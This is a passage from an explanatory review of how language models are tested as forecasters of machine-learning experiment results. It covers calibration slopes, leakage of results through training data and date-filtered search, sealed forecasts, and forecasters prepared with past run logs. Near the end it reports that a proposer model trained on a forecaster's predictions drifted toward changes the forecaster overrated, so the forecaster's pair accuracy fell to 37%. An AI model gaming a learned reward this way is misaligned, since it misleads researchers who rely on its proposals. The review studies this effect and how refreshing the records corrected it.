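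Without perfect information, even the best possible forecast can underestimate a large effect. Suppose two ideas look exactly alike beforehand, but one will raise the score by 2 points and the other will do nothing. The best forecast is 1 point for each. Someone who later checks only the idea with the large effect will find that the forecast was 1 point too low.

The general case needs a little algebra, which Bansal and colleagues do not include. The calculation here is separate from theirs and uses their published figures. Write P for the prediction and Y for the outcome. Two different lines can be fitted to the same points:

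- Predictions as a function of outcomes, with slope b = Cov(P, Y) / Var(Y). This is the slope that Bansal and colleagues report.
- Outcomes as a function of predictions, with slope c = Cov(P, Y) / Var(P). This is the reverse slope.

Multiplying them gives b × c = Cov(P, Y)² / (Var(P) × Var(Y)), which is R².

An ideal forecaster makes each prediction equal to the average outcome of all the ideas that look the same to it. When it predicts a gain of 1σ, those ideas gain 1σ on average, so c = 1 and therefore b = R². An ideal forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a reported slope of 0.49, well below 1 and below Opus 5.5's 0.61.

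The reverse slope, R² / b, shows whether the predictions are the right size for someone acting on them. For Opus 5.5, it is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.80.

| Forecaster | Reported slope b | Ideal slope for the same R² | Reverse slope c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
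| Kimi K3 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

All five reverse slopes are below 1, which suggests the predictions are slightly too extreme. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1σ, a team can expect about 0.8σ.

A team that accepted the published conclusion might try to correct the forecasts by dividing them by 0.61. If the outcomes have a variance of 1, forecasting the average effect every time gives a mean squared error of 1. Opus 5.5's predictions give 0.54, ignoring any error in the average forecast. Multiplying the predictions by 0.8 would lower their error to 0.51, but dividing them by 0.61 would raise it to 1.04, which is worse than forecasting the average effect every time.

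Random variation between training runs makes the reported slope even less suitable as a test. It increases the variance of the outcomes, which lowers b, but does not change c on average. Rerunning the same ideas on a noisier task would therefore make the same forecasts seem to understate the effects more.

Bansal and colleagues' description of their data is still accurate, because the ideas that turned out to have large effects were predicted to have smaller ones on average. A team can't use that fact, since it doesn't know in advance which ideas those are. The reverse slopes also come from rounded figures, without confidence intervals, and a few extreme ideas could have shifted them. A straight line also wouldn't show whether a forecaster judges most ideas well but is too cautious about the rare ones with large effects. Anyone can check for this with the dataset Bansal and colleagues released,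 by grouping the ideas by predicted effect and comparing each group's average prediction with its average outcome. The same check works for effect forecasts in other fields, such as economics.

### Predicting a benchmark score from a description

The interventions so far changed a program and kept the task fixed. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) instead hold the model fixed and vary the benchmark. Their forecaster reads a description of a benchmark and predicts the score that GPT-4 or GPT-4o obtained on it. They hope such forecasts will help researchers avoid spending money on benchmarks that are too easy or too hard.

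PRECOG, a dataset later renamed EvalCast, has 2,290 records from 1,519 papers. GPT-5-mini wrote the descriptions from the papers, leaving out the benchmark's name and all results. All scores run from 0 to 100, so there is no need to divide by σ. The measure is mean absolute error, the average distance in points between forecast and result.

GPT-5 had a mean absolute error of 14.8 points on 1,523 records from 2025, which were held out by date. Always forecasting the test set's average score would have given an error of 23.0, and the smaller model Qwen3-32B had an error of 19.6. Two statistical methods that learned from the wording of other descriptions had errors of 21.2 and 21.4, which suggests that GPT-5 was doing more than matching each benchmark to similar ones. GPT-5's error on records from 2023 and 2024 was almost the same, at 14.7, so remembered results probably contributed little.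 In a small pilot, seven doctoral students had an error of 19.6 on 140 forecasts, compared with 21.7 for always forecasting the average.

However, the descriptions may hint at the scores. GPT-5-mini had the score when it wrote each description, because it needed the number to find the right entry in the paper. The descriptions include a part on what makes the task difficult, and a low score, such as 6% for GPT-4o, may lead the model to make the task sound harder than it otherwise would. A check of 60 descriptions found none that gave away the score, but slanted wording would be much harder to notice.

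Park and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they collected new papers as they came out and made forecasts before search engines had indexed them. This produced 79 records from 52 papers. They discarded any forecast for which web search had found the target paper. GPT-5 with web search had an error of 14.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the average rule, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.78 with the results. On the 23 records where its confidence was above 50%, its error was 9.3 points.

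This streaming test leaves almost no time for the results to spread, so it is stronger than an ordinary dated hold-out. The forecasts were still not sealed, because the experiments were finished and the papers were public. The descriptions also came from the same process as before, so they carry the same risk of hinting at the results.

An average error of 14 points is larger than the effect of many interventions, but the error can be smaller when a team forecasts its model's score before and after a change and subtracts one from the other. Forecasts for similar settings often share some of their error, and subtraction removes the shared part. Park and colleagues tested something close to this with pairs of results that differed only in which subset of a benchmark they came from. GPT-5 ordered well over half of the pairs correctly, and did better when the real gap was wider. Qwen3-32B's mean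 absolute error was only four or five points higher than GPT-5's, but its accuracy on the pairs was nearly 20 percentage points lower. The average error on separate scores is therefore a poor guide to how well a forecaster compares similar alternatives.

In another test, the researchers changed only the number of answer options in 50 benchmark descriptions. When the number rose from 2 to 20, GPT-5's forecasts fell in all 50 cases, by 15.6 points on average. The direction makes sense, but nobody built the altered benchmarks, so the size of the predicted drop is untested.

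Among the 100 worst forecasts of accuracy, 34 were too close to the score that random guessing would give. Another 32 underestimated how mistakes accumulate when a task takes several dependent steps.

### Predicting the next result in a series

Researchers usually forecast an experiment after seeing the results of earlier ones, and one test in *TasteVal* reproduces that situation. The benchmark's main comparison of AI systems with human experts uses eight unpublished tasks, such as selecting training data or aligning a model against adversarial prompts. The person or system under test decides what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU.

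Twenty-four experts with research experience related to the benchmark's tasks were each paid to study the literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the expert baseline for that task. The baseline needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This ratio does not directly measure who forecasts better, because the experts designed experiments but did not forecast their results.

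The forecasting test used 1,173 experiments from 120 of these attempts across four tasks, including some designed by people. The forecaster read the task, the proposed experiment, and the descriptions and scores of the earlier experiments in the same attempt, then predicted the proposed experiment's score.

The error measure divides each forecast's mistake by the average size of the earlier changes in score. Suppose the first three experiments in an attempt scored 3.50, 3.40 and 3.46. The scores changed by 0.10 and then 0.06, an average of 0.08. If the forecaster predicts 3.40 for the fourth experiment and the result is 3.44, the mistake of 0.04 counts as 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5. The researchers capped each value at 2, so that a few very inaccurate forecasts could not dominate the average, and then averaged the values within tasks and across tasks.

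For comparison, a simple rule that predicts the next score will equal the last one has an error of 0.608, and one that predicts it will equal the best score so far has an error of 0.561. If scores kept changing as much as they did at the start, the first rule's error would be about 1 before capping. Its actual error is lower, which suggests that scores change less as an attempt goes on.

No forecaster can reach zero error, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time it is run. To estimate the lowest possible error, the researchers reran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds and got 0.211. This estimate is probably too low, since it leaves out differences in how the coding agent would implement the same description.

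*TasteVal* reports that models have closed half the gap between the last-score rule and this floor, which corresponds to an error of about 0.41. If the gap is measured from the better of the two simple rules, they have closed about 43% of it. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. Extending the trend, the researchers estimate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. That date depends on the estimated floor and on their choice to fit an S-shaped curve.

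If a forecaster predicts an effect smaller than the variation in scores between identical runs, one run cannot show whether the forecast was right. In the transcripts that the researchers reviewed, the strongest attempts by human experts began by measuring this variation, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

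## Keeping the results out of the forecaster's reach

Random variation between runs makes a test less precise, and a tester can reduce it by repeating runs or adding questions, but adding questions doesn't correct a score inflated by leaked results. Suppose a forecaster would be right 60% of the time without leaks, but the results of 10% of the questions have leaked and it answers all of those correctly. Its measured accuracy is then 0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 60% = 64%. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the forecaster would appear to beat experts who score 60%.

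If a share L of the questions has leaked and the true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is L + (1 − L) × a. Wen and colleagues' system scored 63.6% on unpublished pairs and 77% on published ones. If 63.6% were its true accuracy, about 37% of the published pairs would have to have leaked to produce the higher score. That seems too many for leakage to explain the whole gap, and the unpublished set was small.

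### Results in the training data

A model's stated knowledge cut-off is a weak guarantee that it hasn't seen later results. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish the date to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to separate training data from test questions. The date may also cover only the main body of training text, not the examples of preferred answers that developers collect later.

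Paleka and colleagues give an example with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model gave its cut-off as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When its instructions put the cut-off in November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. The researchers don't treat this as proof of leakage, because press reports in October had discussed a possible visit and the date could have been a guess.

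Independent measurements sometimes disagree with a model's stated cut-off date. *Re-Search* (2026) lists May 2025 as the documented cut-off of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but cites an audit of the model's behaviour that puts it in July. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for the dates at which a model's knowledge of events drops. For Claude Sonnet 4, it found drops at February 2023 and December 2024, while the developer gives January 2025 as the cut-off and the model's own answer is April 2024. A model's knowledge can evidently decline in stages, so no single date describes it well.

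Another method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares a model's perplexity on versions of the same material from different months and takes the month with the lowest relative perplexity as the effective cut-off. This finds the month that best matches the training data, but the model may still have seen some papers from later months.

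The safest limit is the model's release date, because the weights can't contain anything later unless the developer updates them. Paleka and colleagues recommend using that date, or at least adding a few months to the stated training cut-off. Even then, the system prompt that a provider adds to every conversation can contain recent facts. Results can also circulate before the paper comes out, and even Park and colleagues' streaming test could not rule this out.

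### Search results from after the question

An AI forecaster with a search tool can find a result that was not in its training data. Testers usually try to prevent this by limiting the search to pages dated before the question. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on about 390 resolved questions about world events, with roughly 100 pages per question. With Google's filter, the search returned at least one page with major information from after the question's date for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that gave away the answer for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

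Some site owners had updated a page without changing its date, and some sites displayed the wrong date. Some old articles had a sidebar linking to recent news. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which gave away the answer to a question about whether there would be one before 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how leaks affect forecasts, using 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. The open model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only pages without leaks, hardly better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. When it read only pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it, its score improved to 0.108. An ordinary test would probably show a smaller effect, because not every question has such a page and the forecaster would have to find it among many others.

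A preprint server may also list a paper under the date of its first version but supply the latest version, which may include results added since. The order of search results can leak later information even when every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Similarly, a search for training methods from 2023 may rank those that later proved successful above the rest.

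If the forecaster searches only pages saved before the results existed, it cannot see later edits to those pages. The search ranking can still reflect later knowledge, so Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word matching or with an older model. They acknowledge that the forecaster may then find much less of the useful material.

### Questions and summaries written afterwards

Someone who knows a result can give it away by choosing to ask about it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the tester is marking answers in 2025 can infer that she didn't. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set, and at least 10% in another, had been settled early and needed no forecasting.

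The wording of a question can hint at its answer. For example, hardly anyone would ask whether a training run's error will jump after step 40,000 unless it had jumped. One way to check for such hints is to train a simple classifier to predict the answers from the wording alone. On one set of yes/no questions generated from news reports, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy. If the classifier fails, the questions may still give away their answers, because a language model may notice cues that the classifier couldn't learn from a few hundred questions. It is safer to generate the questions by applying a fixed template to every experiment before anyone reads the results.

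Method summaries taken from finished papers can also hint at the results, even with every score removed, because researchers write their papers after seeing the results. They may name the method after the component that helped most, explain that component at length and leave out the ones they dropped. The settings they list may be the best ones from an earlier search. A forecaster who reads the summary therefore judges the finished version of an idea, while a team planning an experiment has only the first version. Checking the summaries for leaked scores wouldn't detect this difference. A tester can avoid it by using plans written before the experiment, as Vivalt did in economics.

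### Experiments that never become questions

Selective publication determines which experiments a tester can ask about, even though it doesn't reveal any particular result. Papers mostly report methods that worked, so a test built from them contains few of the failures that a team most needs to foresee, and no check on the published papers can recover the missing experiments.

Complete experiment logs are less selective, but a tester can reintroduce selection when cleaning the data. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) predicts a training run's loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, from the run's settings. Some of its data comes from Marin, a project that trains language models in public. The researchers removed unfinished runs, unstable runs, and any run whose final loss was more than 0.3 above that of the best run with the same model size and amount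 of data.

Leaving out abnormal runs is sensible when fitting a formula, but the measured accuracy then applies only to normal runs, and a team deciding whether to start a run doesn't know if it will be normal. Zhao and colleagues included some runs that eventually failed in their tests, and none of their forecasters, whether language models or statistical methods, could reliably tell these from healthy runs in advance.

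### What the usual checks can miss

*Recall probes* test whether a model recalls the material. *DeepResearch Arena* (2025) gave models the first half of each task description and compared their continuations with the hidden half. A close match suggests that the model was trained on the text, but a poor match is weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can recall that a method worked without recalling the wording of the description.

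A tester can also ask the model whether it knows the result, but the answer may be wrong. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) checks such answers on 2,226 facts, measuring accuracy separately for facts a model claims to know and facts it denies knowing. A tester could do the same with older results that were probably in the training data. If the model denies knowing many of these results but still gets them right more often than chance, its denials about the test questions are weak evidence that it hasn't seen those results.

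*Audits of the answers* look for knowledge that the forecaster shouldn't have. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) flags an answer only if it contains a name that first became public after the cut-off and that the model could not have invented. This rule produces few false alarms, but it misses answers that use a leaked result without including such a name.

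Telling a model to ignore later information is not a safe substitute for keeping that information out of its reach. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tests prompts that tell a model to answer as if it had no information from after a given date. On one measure, the model succeeds if its answer differs from the one it would otherwise give. A model could pass by using the actual result to avoid the right answer, so its forecast would still depend on that result.

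*Dropping the best-predicted papers* tests whether a few leaked papers account for a good score. It works poorly for yes/no questions, because removing correct answers lowers the score whether or not they leaked. If a forecaster gets 64 out of 100 right and the tester removes ten correct answers, the score falls to 54 out of 90, or 60%. That is the true accuracy if those ten leaked, but too low if none did. The check is more useful for effect forecasts, where remembered results tend to be almost exact. If the forecaster still beats a simple rule after the tester removes its closest predictions, a few leaked papers can't explain its whole score, although slight leakage across many papers could.

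*Comparing accuracy before and after the training cut-off* can show how much the forecaster depends on memory. If accuracy falls from 70% on earlier results to 62% on later ones, the forecaster may have remembered some of the earlier results, or the later questions may be harder. An older model whose cut-off precedes both periods can help separate these explanations. If the older model's accuracy falls from 63% to 58%, harder questions account for about five of the eight points, and memory may explain the other three. This assumes that the questions became harder by the same amount for both models. The comparison also can't detect leakage that affects both periods equally, such as hints in the descriptions.

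### Criticism of claims about human-level forecasting

Most published criticism of these tests concerns forecasts of world events, but much of it applies to experiments too. Besides leakage, Paleka and colleagues question what a good score would mean. A model that matches a crowd of human forecasters may have copied the crowd's published forecasts. Many questions may also depend on one event, such as an election, so a forecaster that bets everything on one outcome has a good chance of ranking first. Similarly, twenty questions about fine-tuning the same model could all depend on how easily that model changes. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that such flaws inflated earlier claims, but that the tests can't rule it out.

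FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a forum post from September 2024, criticises four papers that claimed human-level or better performance. FutureSearch declares a conflict of interest because it builds AI forecasting systems. The post proposes that a "superhuman" forecaster should consistently beat the crowd's forecast on many randomly selected questions from a good forecasting platform.

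One of the four papers, by Schoenegger and colleagues, used 31 questions and counted two forecasters as equally good if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so by that standard it was no better than someone who always said 50%, which scores 0.25. Another paper, by Halawi and colleagues, reported 0.179 for its system and 0.149 for the crowd. FutureSearch considers the study careful but objects to its claim that the system "nears" the crowd, because the paper calls a difference of 0.02 large.

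The other two papers had problems with timing. Hsieh and colleagues compared human forecasts from 15 April 2024 with model forecasts made later, and relied on Google's date filter to keep the models from seeing what had happened in between. Phan and colleagues' results suffered from leaked data, according to FutureSearch, and did not hold up on another set of questions. These criticisms concern systems from 2024, so they are poor evidence of how well current models forecast. The objection to the wide margin applies to any test in which researchers call a model equal to experts because they found no significant difference.

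### Sealing a forecast

Sealing the forecast before the experiment prevents the result from leaking by any of these routes. The team with the flattering model would proceed as follows.

1. **Write the question and the resolution rule.** For example, "Will method A lower the rate of flattering answers by at least 5 points on these 200 prompts, averaged over three training runs?" The rule must also cover crashed runs and changes of plan.
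2. **Fix the forecaster.** Record the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, any search tool and the way of combining repeated answers. "The latest version" is too vague, because the provider may replace the model.
3. **Record the forecast.** Save the full answer in a file with the question, the rule and a long random string. Compute the file's hash and post it somewhere that an outside party will date it.
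4. **Hide the forecast from the people running the experiment.** Someone else should hold the file.
5. **Run the experiment as planned.** Log every departure from the plan.
6. **Resolve the question.** Someone who hasn't seen the forecast should apply the rule.
7. **Publish everything.** Release the files for all the sealed forecasts, including those for experiments that failed or never took place.

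The random string matters because many forecasts are easy to guess. If the file contained only a known question and a whole-number percentage, anyone could compute the hashes for all 101 possible forecasts and see which one matched. The team also needs the outside party's date because a hash alone doesn't show when they made the forecast.

People running an experiment make many small decisions that can affect its result. If they know that method A was forecast to fail, they may accept a poor first result, but if it was forecast to succeed, they may look for a bug, fix it and run the method again. Both reactions make the forecast more likely to come true, even if no one intends to cheat. A competitive team might instead work harder to prove the forecast wrong.

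The forecast can also influence which experiments the team runs. If the team drops every method the forecaster rates poorly, nobody learns whether those low ratings were right. To test the forecaster while also using it to choose methods, the team could run a small random sample of the rejected methods.

### Forecasts on Marin's public experiments

Outsiders can seal forecasts of other people's experiments if the experimenters announce their plans. Marin describes each experiment in a GitHub issue, which is a public entry on the code-hosting site. Its records include failed experiments. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links many issues to their conclusions, such as which learning rate schedule worked best. An issue need not state a rule for resolving forecasts, so an outside tester would have to write one.

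Marin has made at least one forecast of its own. Before it started training a model with 129 billion parameters in spring 2026, it preregistered a loss of 2.252. The run achieved a lower loss, according to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), which reproduces part of a post by Percy Liang. But the people training the model knew the forecast and had an obvious reason to beat it.

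Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, later forecast the loss of a much larger Marin model, with about 535 billion parameters. They used TabPFN, a model that predicts from tables of numbers and is not a language model. On 25 August 2026, with 3.84% of the training done, they gave it data from four smaller runs and the first five measurements from the large one, then froze its forecast five hours before the next measurement.

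Over the next 14 measurements, the forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for Marin's official formula. All 14 results fell within the forecast's 90% intervals. However, the formula had not used the first five measurements, and without them TabPFN's error was 0.0788, worse than the formula's. Li and Liu acknowledge that their test doesn't show whether using the smaller runs gave a better forecast than extending the large run's own curve. The 14 results also lie on one fairly smooth curve, so they are much weaker evidence than 14 separate experiments would be.

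The sealing was also incomplete. Li and Liu settled the scoring rules only after the first two results had arrived, and the date comes from their own version-control record, which no independent registry confirms. By 24 September, the public log listed the run as crashed. The last scored measurement came at 14.61% of the planned training, so their forecast of a final loss of 2.031 remains untested.

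Language models also forecast the results of Marin's runs in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, but those runs had already finished. Nobody appears to have published a language model's sealed forecasts for Marin's planned experiments. An outside group could produce them without paying for any training. It would seal a forecast for every new issue over some period, each before the experiment's first results appear in the public logs. Covering every issue would prevent the group from favouring experiments that seemed easy to predict.

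## Preparing the forecaster with past results and training

A forecasting test scores a model together with its prompt, any past results in that prompt, and any training on similar questions. Changing this preparation can affect the score more than changing the model, as it did when Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on paper outcomes. A poor score from a model given only a prompt is therefore weak evidence that a better-prepared forecaster would also do poorly.

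The team with the flattering model probably has a log of earlier fine-tuning runs. It could put the log in the forecaster's prompt or train the forecaster on it. Researchers have tried both with ordinary machine learning experiments.

### Putting past results in the prompt

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used 2,653 records of their own experiments, which took 171,862 hours on H100 GPUs. The records come from nine environments. Each environment is a fixed starting point with its own reference model, data, compute budget and benchmark, and each experiment changes something about it. Six environments cover pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), two cover later training in maths and coding, and one covers how fast a finished model produces text.

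A record describes the environment, including the reference model's scores, and gives the change as code or settings. It also includes the measurements, the gain over the reference model, the random seed, and whether the run finished.

Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from experiments whose results it had not seen. It had either no records, records from the same environment, or records only from other environments. The test used held-out, unpublished results from the researchers' own runs.

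Two statistical rules that used the same records served as baselines. The nearest-neighbour rule finds the past changes whose descriptions are most similar to the new one and predicts their median gain. Ridge regression fits a weight to each feature of a change, with a penalty on large weights, and adds up the weights to predict the gain. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains within each environment.

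| Environment | Records | Questions | Opus 5, no records | Nearest neighbour | Ridge | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, OLMo3-100M | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining, diffusion model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Maths training | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Coding training | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Text generation speed | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

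Records from the same environment raised Opus 5's mean rank correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. Ridge regression, a simple formula, averaged about 0.60 with records. That was higher than Opus 5 without records, by about a third of the improvement that records gave Opus 5.

The methods ranked differently when the records came from other environments. Wang and colleagues tested the forecaster on each of five pretraining environments in turn, giving it 244 records from the other four. Opus 5's mean rank correlation was 0.628 without records and 0.729 with them, both higher than the averages for the nearest-neighbour rule (0.36) and ridge regression (0.25).

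The improvement of 0.10 is less certain than the improvement within environments, and its 95% interval includes zero for two of the five targets. The records helped Opus 5 rank the changes more than they helped it predict the size of their effects. Its average error fell only from 0.0131 to 0.0122 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether better rankings lead to better choices. They repeatedly divided the test experiments into groups of 16 and let each forecaster pick three. The loss is the gain of the best experiment in the group minus the gain of the best one picked. Records reduced this loss by 58.2% on average within environments and by 52.2% across environments. Both rules were better than Opus 5 with records at picking settings for text generation speed, although Opus 5 had the higher rank correlation there.

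Those percentages describe small absolute differences. Across environments, picking at random lost 0.0111 bits per byte on average, Opus 5 without records lost 0.0025, and Opus 5 with records lost 0.0012. Opus 5 therefore avoided about 77% of the random loss without records and 89% with them. The 0.0013 reduction from adding records is about a quarter of the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same reference model. Each target had only 71 test experiments, so a few of them could account for much of the difference.

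A comparison of 13 language models on the OLMo3-100M questions provides the clearest evidence that preparation matters. Their rank correlations ranged from −0.362 to 0.621 without records and from 0.638 to 0.896 with them, so even the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest without. More reasoning alone added very little. Someone who tested only the weaker models without records might have concluded that language models can't rank these experiments.

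In a longer test, Wang and colleagues replayed a search over experiments they had already run. In each of eight rounds, the forecaster received sixteen new candidates and picked three. Its best gain was 15.8% higher when it started with records from the same environment than when it started with none, and 11.6% higher when it started with records from other environments. Every version also received the results of its own earlier picks, so these figures measure only the benefit of the starting records.

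Sixteen forecasts cost about $6.30, or 5% of the price of a typical experiment in the study. Producing all of the records would cost about $516,000 at the $3 per GPU-hour that Wang and colleagues assume. Few teams would pay that just to prepare a forecaster, but a team can reuse a log of experiments it ran for other reasons at almost no cost.

### When similar cases mislead

Past results can also make a forecast worse. One test question concerned a proposed change in the Nanochat environment, a variant of the optimiser Muon (an optimiser is a rule for updating a model's weights during training).

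Similar changes had mostly improved the score in the other environments, so the nearest-neighbour rule predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But the records from those environments probably compared Muon with a different optimiser, whereas Nanochat's reference model already used Muon, so this question compared two forms of it. The change worsened the score by 0.036, about six times the standard deviation between repeated Nanochat runs. Opus 5 without any records had predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035.

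The team with the flattering model could make the same mistake. Suppose its log shows that a dataset of blunt answers lowered flattery by 12 points in an earlier model. If the new model's developers have already trained it on similar data, the dataset may have little further effect. A forecaster couldn't tell this from the method and result alone, so the log also needs to describe the starting model.

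Wang and colleagues don't report what Opus 5 predicted for this change when it had the records, so the example shows how the simple rule fails but not that a language model avoids the error. Over all 71 Nanochat questions, records from other environments raised Opus 5's rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.71. The nearest-neighbour rule scored −0.17 with the same records, which is worse than guessing.

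### Training a model on half a million runs

A prompt has room for a few hundred records, but training can use many more. *MLE-World* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written and run for 17 machine learning competitions. The model reads a program, a description of the data, the installed software and the time limit, then predicts what the program would print, including any error message, the training log and the validation score. About 59% of the training programs had crashed or run out of time.

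The researchers tested the forecaster on 1,700 new programs for the same competitions, 100 from each. Another language model judged whether the predicted and real outputs matched, and it agreed with human labels on 96.7% of 120 cases. The predicted main result of a successful run had to be within 15% of the real one, and for a crash, both outputs had to indicate the same cause. The strongest competing model without fine-tuning was the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

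| Forecaster | Output matches | Type of error correct | Validation score within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 4B model | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Copy the most similar training program's record | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| Most common error type and median score for the competition | – | 34.2% | 55.2% |

Much of the fine-tuned model's lead on validation scores comes from information about which scores are normal. Predictions of a typical score for the competition were right three times as often as those from DeepSeek, which had no past results to use. The fine-tuned model's lead on screen output is better evidence that it learned how programs behave, because copying the most similar record did worse than DeepSeek on that task. The fine-tuned model identified the error type for every program with a syntax error, which is visible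 in the code, but for only 62% of those that ran out of time.

DeepSeek might have done much better with a few similar records in its prompt. The paper does not test this, so its results don't show whether training on records is better than including some of them in a larger model's prompt.

The researchers also used the predictions to guide a research agent. At each step, the agent used the predicted outputs to choose which of four programs to run. Over 12 hours, the best version of this method reached an average leaderboard percentile of 52.1, compared with 45.4 for the ordinary agent. In another test, the agent skipped the real run when the model was confident in its prediction, unless the model predicted a new best score. This reduced the time spent running programs by 30% to 40%, with no clear loss of quality. However, each result averages only three attempts per competition, and most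 of the differences between versions are within the margin of error.

### Using forecasts to train a model that proposes experiments

The forecaster in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* is GPT-6 Sol with past records in its prompt, and its weights never change. The researchers used its forecasts to train a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose better changes to language models, rewarding each proposal according to the gain GPT-6 Sol predicted for it. Several of the researchers also worked on Wang and colleagues' study, so the two studies don't provide independent support for the method.

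Running every proposal would have been too expensive. The researchers estimate that 100 training updates, with 32 situations per update and 8 proposals per situation, would require 25,600 experiments. At 45 GPU-hours each, these would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. The researchers instead ran 100 experiments before training and another 100 during it.

They then tested the proposals with real training runs on tasks they had kept out of training. The tests covered 60 situations with ordinary language models and 18 with diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked words. Each proposer suggested four changes per situation. The table shows the average gain, in thousandths of a bit per byte for ordinary models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models.

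| Proposer | Ordinary models | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.9 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained on forecasts | 17.1 | 7.1 |

One family, Qwen3, accounts for much of the average gain for ordinary models. Without Qwen3, the trained model's gain was 4.4 and the best rival's was 3.1. On NanoChat, the trained model's proposals made the score slightly worse on average, and GPT-6 Sol with records did better in all 17 situations. The kind of training also matters, since fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B directly on 300 past proposals lowered its average for ordinary models to −12.2.

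In one version of the study, the researchers never updated GPT-6 Sol's 100 records, and its forecasts became less accurate as the proposals changed. Early in the proposer's training, GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 37%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because training had pushed the proposer towards changes that GPT-6 Sol overrated.

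One such change altered how much text NanoChat processed between weight updates. None of the 100 records covered it. GPT-6 Sol predicted that it would clearly improve results, but it made them clearly worse. The share of NanoChat proposals that used this change rose from about 30% to 79%.

In the main version, the researchers paused three times to run proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highly and add the results to its records. The first round included seven proposals with the NanoChat change, and five made the model worse. GPT-6 Sol then predicted a loss, and the share fell to 8%. Its accuracy on pairs stayed at 61% or above throughout an extended run with a fourth update. To check that the records made the difference, the researchers had it judge the same late proposals with each set of records. It was right on 44% of pairs with the old records and 61% with the new ones.

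Giving the forecaster more results doesn't always help. When the researchers randomly chose which proposals to run, one that replaced part of OLMo's attention mechanism happened to improve its task by 1.43%. This single lucky result misled GPT-6 Sol into favouring the whole family of similar changes, which then made up 53% of the proposals for the OLMo test tasks and made the models worse on average.

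A good test score applies to the kind of proposals in the test. If a team uses the forecaster to search for promising methods, the search will tend to find methods the forecaster overrates. The team should keep running some of the top-rated methods and score those forecasts separately.

### What preparation requires of the test

Preparation can inflate a forecaster's test score in new ways. The first is through near-duplicates, which are test questions that closely resemble a record the forecaster has seen. Suppose the team's log has a result for method A after two rounds of training, and a test question is about method A after three. The forecaster can do well by repeating the logged result. Doing well on such questions is useful if the team only wants to adjust method A, but it's poor evidence of how the forecaster would judge a new method.

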